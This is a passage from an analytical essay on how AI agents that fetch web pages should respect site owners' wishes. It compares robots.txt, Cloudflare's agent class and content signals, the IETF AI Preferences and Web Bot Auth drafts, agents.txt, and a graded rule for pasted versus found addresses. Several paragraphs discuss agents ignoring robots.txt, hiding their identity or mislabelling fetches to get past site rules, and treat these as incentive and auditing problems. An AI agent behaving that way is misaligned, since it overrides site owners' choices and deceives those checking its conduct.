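One response is to keep two classes, crawler and user agent, and move the line between them. Robots.txt would then apply to all 90 pages of the fan-out under the address test, or to the 60 linked pages under the link test. Existing robots.txt files would work without changes. But an installer that wrote an asterisk rule to keep out training crawlers may be happy for an agent to recommend its heat pumps. With only two classes, that rule would block both unless the installer had written separate rules for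 them by name.

A third class for agents avoids this problem, and Cloudflare introduced one on 1 July 2026. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, divide AI traffic into Search, Agent and Training. Search bots build a database to answer later questions, and training bots collect material for models. Agents act for a person, usually in real time, "to get something done right now". The Agent class includes ChatGPT-User and agents that drive a browser, such as Claude operating Chrome. *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up* reports that customers can, for each class, block every page, block only pages with ads, or allow the bot. The free plan also includes these controls.

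Since 15 September, Cloudflare has by default blocked agents and training crawlers, but not search crawlers, from pages with ads at domains new to its network. Lee and Becker's reason for the block is that an ad shows the owner meant a person to see the page.

Suppose one of the fan-out's 30 sites is an installer's blog that carries ads and joined Cloudflare in October. By default, Cloudflare blocks the agent from the blog's pages, but the agent can still fetch an energy office's ad-free site. Cloudflare also blocks the fetch if the household pastes in the blog's address. The reason for the rule applies in both cases, because a household that reads a summary doesn't see the ad, whoever picked the page.

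Cloudflare's other classes include feed readers and link previews, which generally start from an address somebody supplied. Its scheme therefore separates some fetches of supplied addresses from an agent's fetches, but within an agent's fetches it doesn't distinguish links the user pasted from pages the agent found.

In *Building an open Agentic Internet*, another Cloudflare post, Galilee, Papper and Galloni argue more warmly for a third class. They call agents "a new type of actor" with a paying human behind each one, and warn site owners, "Block it and you block your customer." That warning is in tension with a default that blocks agents. It's good advice for a shop, which can sell a heat pump to someone who never saw its pages. But a blog funded by ads has no such customer unless agents pay to read it, which the three authors hope they will.

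The simplest response is to apply robots.txt to every automated fetch, as Anthropic in effect does with Claude-User. The agent would check the file at each of the 30 sites and skip any disallowed pages, and it would do the same for the link the household pasted. Compliance would be much easier to check, because any visit to a disallowed page under the fetcher's name would break the rule, whatever the user had asked for.

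A rule for every automated fetch doesn't quite get rid of the distinction between crawler and user agent, since somebody still has to say which fetches are automated. When Claude clicks a link in a household's Chrome, software chose the link and sent the request. When a person using voice control says "click Rebates", software also sends the request, but the person chose the link. The rule has to cover the first request and leave out the second, so it still depends on who chose the page.

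The remaining response is for each site to state what visitors may do with its pages, or which visitors it admits, regardless of what triggered the fetch. Each of the household's 90 fetches would then be allowed or refused based on whether the site permits AI answers, or whether it trusts the vendor. Most current standards work takes this approach.

### Signals about use

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the standards body that published RFC 9309, has a working group on AI Preferences. The group is developing a vocabulary for site owners' wishes and ways to attach those wishes to pages. Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *AI Preference Attachment*, describe a Content-Usage line that a site can put in robots.txt or send with the page itself. The installer could write:

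```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, search=y
```

A site can let visitors fetch every page and use it for search but ask them not to train models on it. If the site sends this preference only with the page, the agent learns of it after the fetch, so the preference can affect how the agent uses the text but not whether it fetches the page.

The draft *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines only two categories of use, training and search. Suppose a household's agent reads an installer's price list to find the cheapest pump. The agent isn't training a model, and it isn't doing search as the draft defines it, because that category covers applications that direct people to pages and excludes using pages to generate summaries. The installer's preference about the agent's reading is therefore "unknown", and the draft takes no position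 on what an agent should do in that case.

This gap results from disagreement in the group. Open Future (2026), the organisation where Keller works, reports that participants at a London meeting spent most of the discussion on whether to add a category called ai-inference, for a trained model's use of content. In March 2026 one of the chairs said that the group had removed many of the contentious terms, according to minutes published by the IETF (2026). A separate draft vocabulary, posted by the IETF (2025) in September 2025, excludes "user-initiated access of content" altogether, so what the standard covers would depend on the vendors' disputed phrase.

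The group's two documents were due in August 2026, a year later than first planned. The vocabulary draft of 19 August still carried a notice that it didn't reflect the group's consensus. Even a finished standard would leave compliance to the recipient. The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, which contains the group's charter, lists technical enforcement and crawler authentication as outside the group's scope.

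Digital Watch's *Content Signals Policy by Cloudflare lets websites signal data use preferences* explains that Cloudflare already lets site owners signal yes or no, or leave the signal unset, for search indexing, AI input and AI training. AI input comes closest to an agent's live reading, but the robots.txt file that Cloudflare manages for customers leaves that signal unset.

Since July, Cloudflare has also added "use=reference" to that managed file, which lets a bot index a page, quote excerpts and link back. The more permissive level, "full", covers bots that "summarize and reproduce". Read literally, the default is a request that agents not summarise any page, even one the user pasted in. But a summary the agent gives to one person and then discards might fit "immediate", the strictest level, under which a bot stores and reuses nothing. Lee and Becker's short definitions don't make clear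 which level applies to such a summary.

### What a signature proves

Web Bot Auth, another IETF project, deals with identity. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes that every bot sign its requests. The vendor keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address. Each request carries a signature and that address, so the site can fetch the public key and verify the signature. A scraper can copy the name ChatGPT-User, but it can't produce OpenAI's signature without the private key.

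A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the request. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether the site or anyone else authorized the request. In its minimum form, the signature covers only the site's name, so someone who intercepts it could reuse it for other pages on the site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and they let agents sign the path as well.

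If the household's agent signs its 90 requests, each of the 30 sites can recognise the vendor and apply a rule to it, but cannot tell that the household didn't name any of the pages. Meunier and Major put users, authorization and delegation outside the protocol's scope, and say that a "user" may be another system. They let an agent add and sign a header about its intent. A vendor could use this header to say that a user had supplied the address, but the signature would show only that the vendor made the claim.

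Signatures can't expose agents that don't sign. Meunier and Major write that an unsigned request is not evidence that the sender is automated, human or evading anything. An IETF working group took up their proposal on 1 September 2026, so it is an active draft and not yet a standard. Some products, including ChatGPT's cloud browser, already sign their requests.

Two related proposals would give a site more information about the vendor or its customers. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) describes a file in which an agent's operator states the agent's purpose and how many requests to expect. The file describes the agent in general, so it can't record who chose a particular page. Cloudflare has announced Private Access Control Tokens with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. Galilee and colleagues explain that a site that knows a person, for example from their purchases,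 could issue an anonymous token for the person's agent to present elsewhere. The energy office could then learn that another site vouches for the person behind the visit, without learning who they are or what they asked for.

### Agents.txt

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing robots.txt with agents.txt, a file in which a site sets graduated rules for agents according to their intent. Each agent would send headers stating its identity, its purpose and the human it represents. Sites would mostly limit how fast agents fetch pages instead of blocking them.

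Under this scheme, the household's fan-out would stay within almost any rate limit, because it opens only three pages on each site. Its declared purpose might be "compare heat pumps after rebates". The installer would then learn why the agent visited, but not whether the household had asked for the installer's page, unless the format included a field for that.

Bandara and colleagues start from the principle that agents should have the same access as the people they act for, which is the vendors' premise 4. Someone who rejects that premise could still use the file and put stricter rules in it. Bandara and colleagues criticise robots.txt as an honour system, but a site would have to trust an agent's account of its own intent just as much.

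| Mechanism | What a site's rule can depend on | Status in late 2026 | Does it tell the site that a user named the page? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Preferences | Training or search | Draft without consensus | No |
| Cloudflare's content signals | Search, AI input, training, and how much a bot keeps | In use; "use" field still in testing | No |
| Web Bot Auth | Which key holder signed | Working-group draft, with some early use | Only if the vendor adds a statement |
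| Cloudflare's agent class | The bot's usual behaviour | In force, with defaults since September | No |
| agents.txt and its headers | Identity, person represented and intent | Research proposal | Only if the statement of intent includes it |

Most of these mechanisms help sites control load, protect revenue or recognise a visitor, and a site can do all of that without knowing who picked the page. But because none of them identifies who picked the page, they cannot yet support the distinction that the vendors' exemption relies on.

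### Who pays for each rule

Strict rules block agents from pages that their users could open by hand. This is usually only a nuisance, but someone who can't easily operate a browser may have no other way to use the page. Screen readers aren't affected, because they read a page that the person's browser has already loaded. But a person with limited use of their hands might have an agent find the page, scroll through it and fill in the form. Cloudflare's definition puts that agent in the same class as one that opens 90 pages for someone who could open them by hand but prefers not to.

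Standards writers are aware of the problem. The separate AI Preferences vocabulary of September 2025 lists accessibility among the priorities that could justify ignoring a site's preferences. The now-expired draft *AI Preferences Signaling* (Badii, 2025) suggested principles for weighing the effects on end users other than publishers, including their access to information. But an exception for disabled users would be hard to apply to individual fetches. A site could check it only if people disclosed their disability to every site their agent visits, and a vendor could claim it for all its users.

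If every user-initiated fetch is exempt from robots.txt, site owners who don't want machines to read a page have to block them at the server. PPC Land reports that the trade body IAB Australia reached a similar conclusion in its July 2026 guidance, describing robots.txt as an unreliable control for live agents. Cloudflare's customers can block agents with a setting, and Weiss and colleagues report that more than 20% of the web is behind its network. Other site owners may not have such a setting.

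Refusing access can also hurt a site. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. The study looked at crawlers, so refusing live fetches could have a larger or smaller effect.

Vendors that obey robots.txt are also at a disadvantage to those that don't. In TollBit's figures for early 2026, 26% of North American sites disallowed Claude-User. If the fan-out's 30 sites did so at that rate, Claude would miss about eight of them, or 24 of the 90 pages. An agent that ignored robots.txt could read all 90, unless the servers blocked it, and might give the household a better answer. The household would probably notice the quality of the answer but not whether the agent had complied. TollBit's sample consists of publishers, so an agent looking for rebates and installers might meet fewer refusals.

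Honest identification can have the same drawback. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan et al., 2026) reports an October 2026 test of 555 merchants' sites with two automated visitors, a simple bot and a browser without a visible window. Both gave a name that identified them as automated. At 105 sites, or 18.9%, neither could read the home page. The share was 29% for retailers and 43% for the 35 travel sites.

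The team defined a third profile, an assistant that runs in a person's own browser, sends the browser's ordinary name, and has the person approve each step. The 18.9% figure covers only the declared visitors, so it doesn't show how many of the 105 sites would have admitted an ordinary browser. The researchers' bot was also unfamiliar, and some sites that refused it may admit ChatGPT-User. But a developer whose agent keeps being refused when it gives its name has an obvious reason to stop giving it.

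A site that blocks every agent it can recognise may therefore end up with fewer agents that identify themselves and more that hide their identity. Sites can reduce the incentive to hide by giving identified agents something in return, such as access to some pages or a higher rate limit. Blocking agents by default on pages with ads gives them little reason to identify themselves on those pages.

### A graded rule

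A compromise would treat the two kinds of address differently. If a user supplies the exact address of a page, the fetch counts as the user's, and the agent may open the page as a browser would. Pages that the agent finds follow the site's rules for agents. The vendor would use a separate name for each kind of fetch, and the installer could write:

```
User-agent: ExampleAI-Found
Disallow: /
```

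All 90 fetches in the fan-out would use the name ExampleAI-Found, and the agent would skip any page whose owner had disallowed that name. The installer's site would then be closed to the fan-out but open to someone who pastes in its address. Unlike a rule with only two classes, this one lets an owner admit agents while refusing training crawlers.

A site owner might also object to fetches of URLs that users paste in. If the rule ignored that objection, the owner would again have to block IP addresses at the server. A fairer rule would exempt the fetcher for pasted URLs from the asterisk group in robots.txt but require it to obey any group that names it, because an owner who names the fetcher has considered whether to allow it.

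Vendors could apply most of this now. Anthropic's software already tracks addresses, but it would also have to record whether each one came from the user, a search or an earlier page. Lead agents would have to pass that label to their subagents. A limit of perhaps ten pasted addresses per request would prevent bulk pasting. Picking one page from a short list of results could count as supplying its address.

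Developers who build on a vendor's models have a larger loophole. In their applications, the user's messages may come from another program. A company could feed in 10,000 addresses, ten at a time, and every address would look user-supplied. The vendor would have to limit the exemption to its own apps, or make developers vouch that a person had entered each address.

Stored copies that a vendor shares between accounts create a similar problem. If the household pastes in the installer's web address and the vendor keeps the page, a neighbour's agent could use that copy during a fan-out, even though the installer refuses agents that find pages themselves. The vendor would have to keep pages fetched from pasted addresses out of its shared store, or at least recheck each site's rules for agents before reusing its pages.

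A site could verify only part of this. With Web Bot Auth, the vendor could sign the two kinds of request with different keys, as Meunier and Major recommend for agents that a developer wants sites to distinguish. The installer could then verify that a request labelled as pasted came from the vendor, but not that anyone had pasted anything. The label would at least reveal much less about the user than a credential for authenticated delegation.

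Owners could catch some false labels by adding a trap link to each page. The installer's server, for example, could include in the link a random code generated for that visit. If a request for the link arrives a second later under the name for pasted addresses, the user almost certainly didn't paste it. This wouldn't work for search results, because their addresses are public. For those, auditors could ask the assistant open questions and watch their own test sites, much as Chen and colleagues did with pasted addresses. This would let them estimate how often a vendor mislabels its fetches, but not check any particular visit.

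The rule would also need a penalty. Lee and Becker write that Cloudflare will withdraw "Verified" status from bots that abuse its signals about content use, after which its customers' sites no longer admit them. Cloudflare could do the same to bots that use false labels. That would give the rule some force, but it would also make one company the judge of who may read a large part of the web, as Perplexity complained in 2025.

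The graded rule is hardest to apply to agents in the user's own browser. If they send the browser's ordinary name, the site sees neither label. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Comet already gives vendors a reason to work this way, and a stricter rule for pages found by named agents would give them another. The graded rule would therefore depend on vendors labelling requests that they could pass off as a person's.

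The rule would change fairly little for the household. The agent would finish its research using the sites that allow it and list the ones that don't. If the installer's price list looked important, someone in the household could select it, and the agent would open it because the user chose it. An installer worried about agents trawling its site might well accept this. A publisher that depends on advertising probably wouldn't, because the person who selected the page still never sees the ads.
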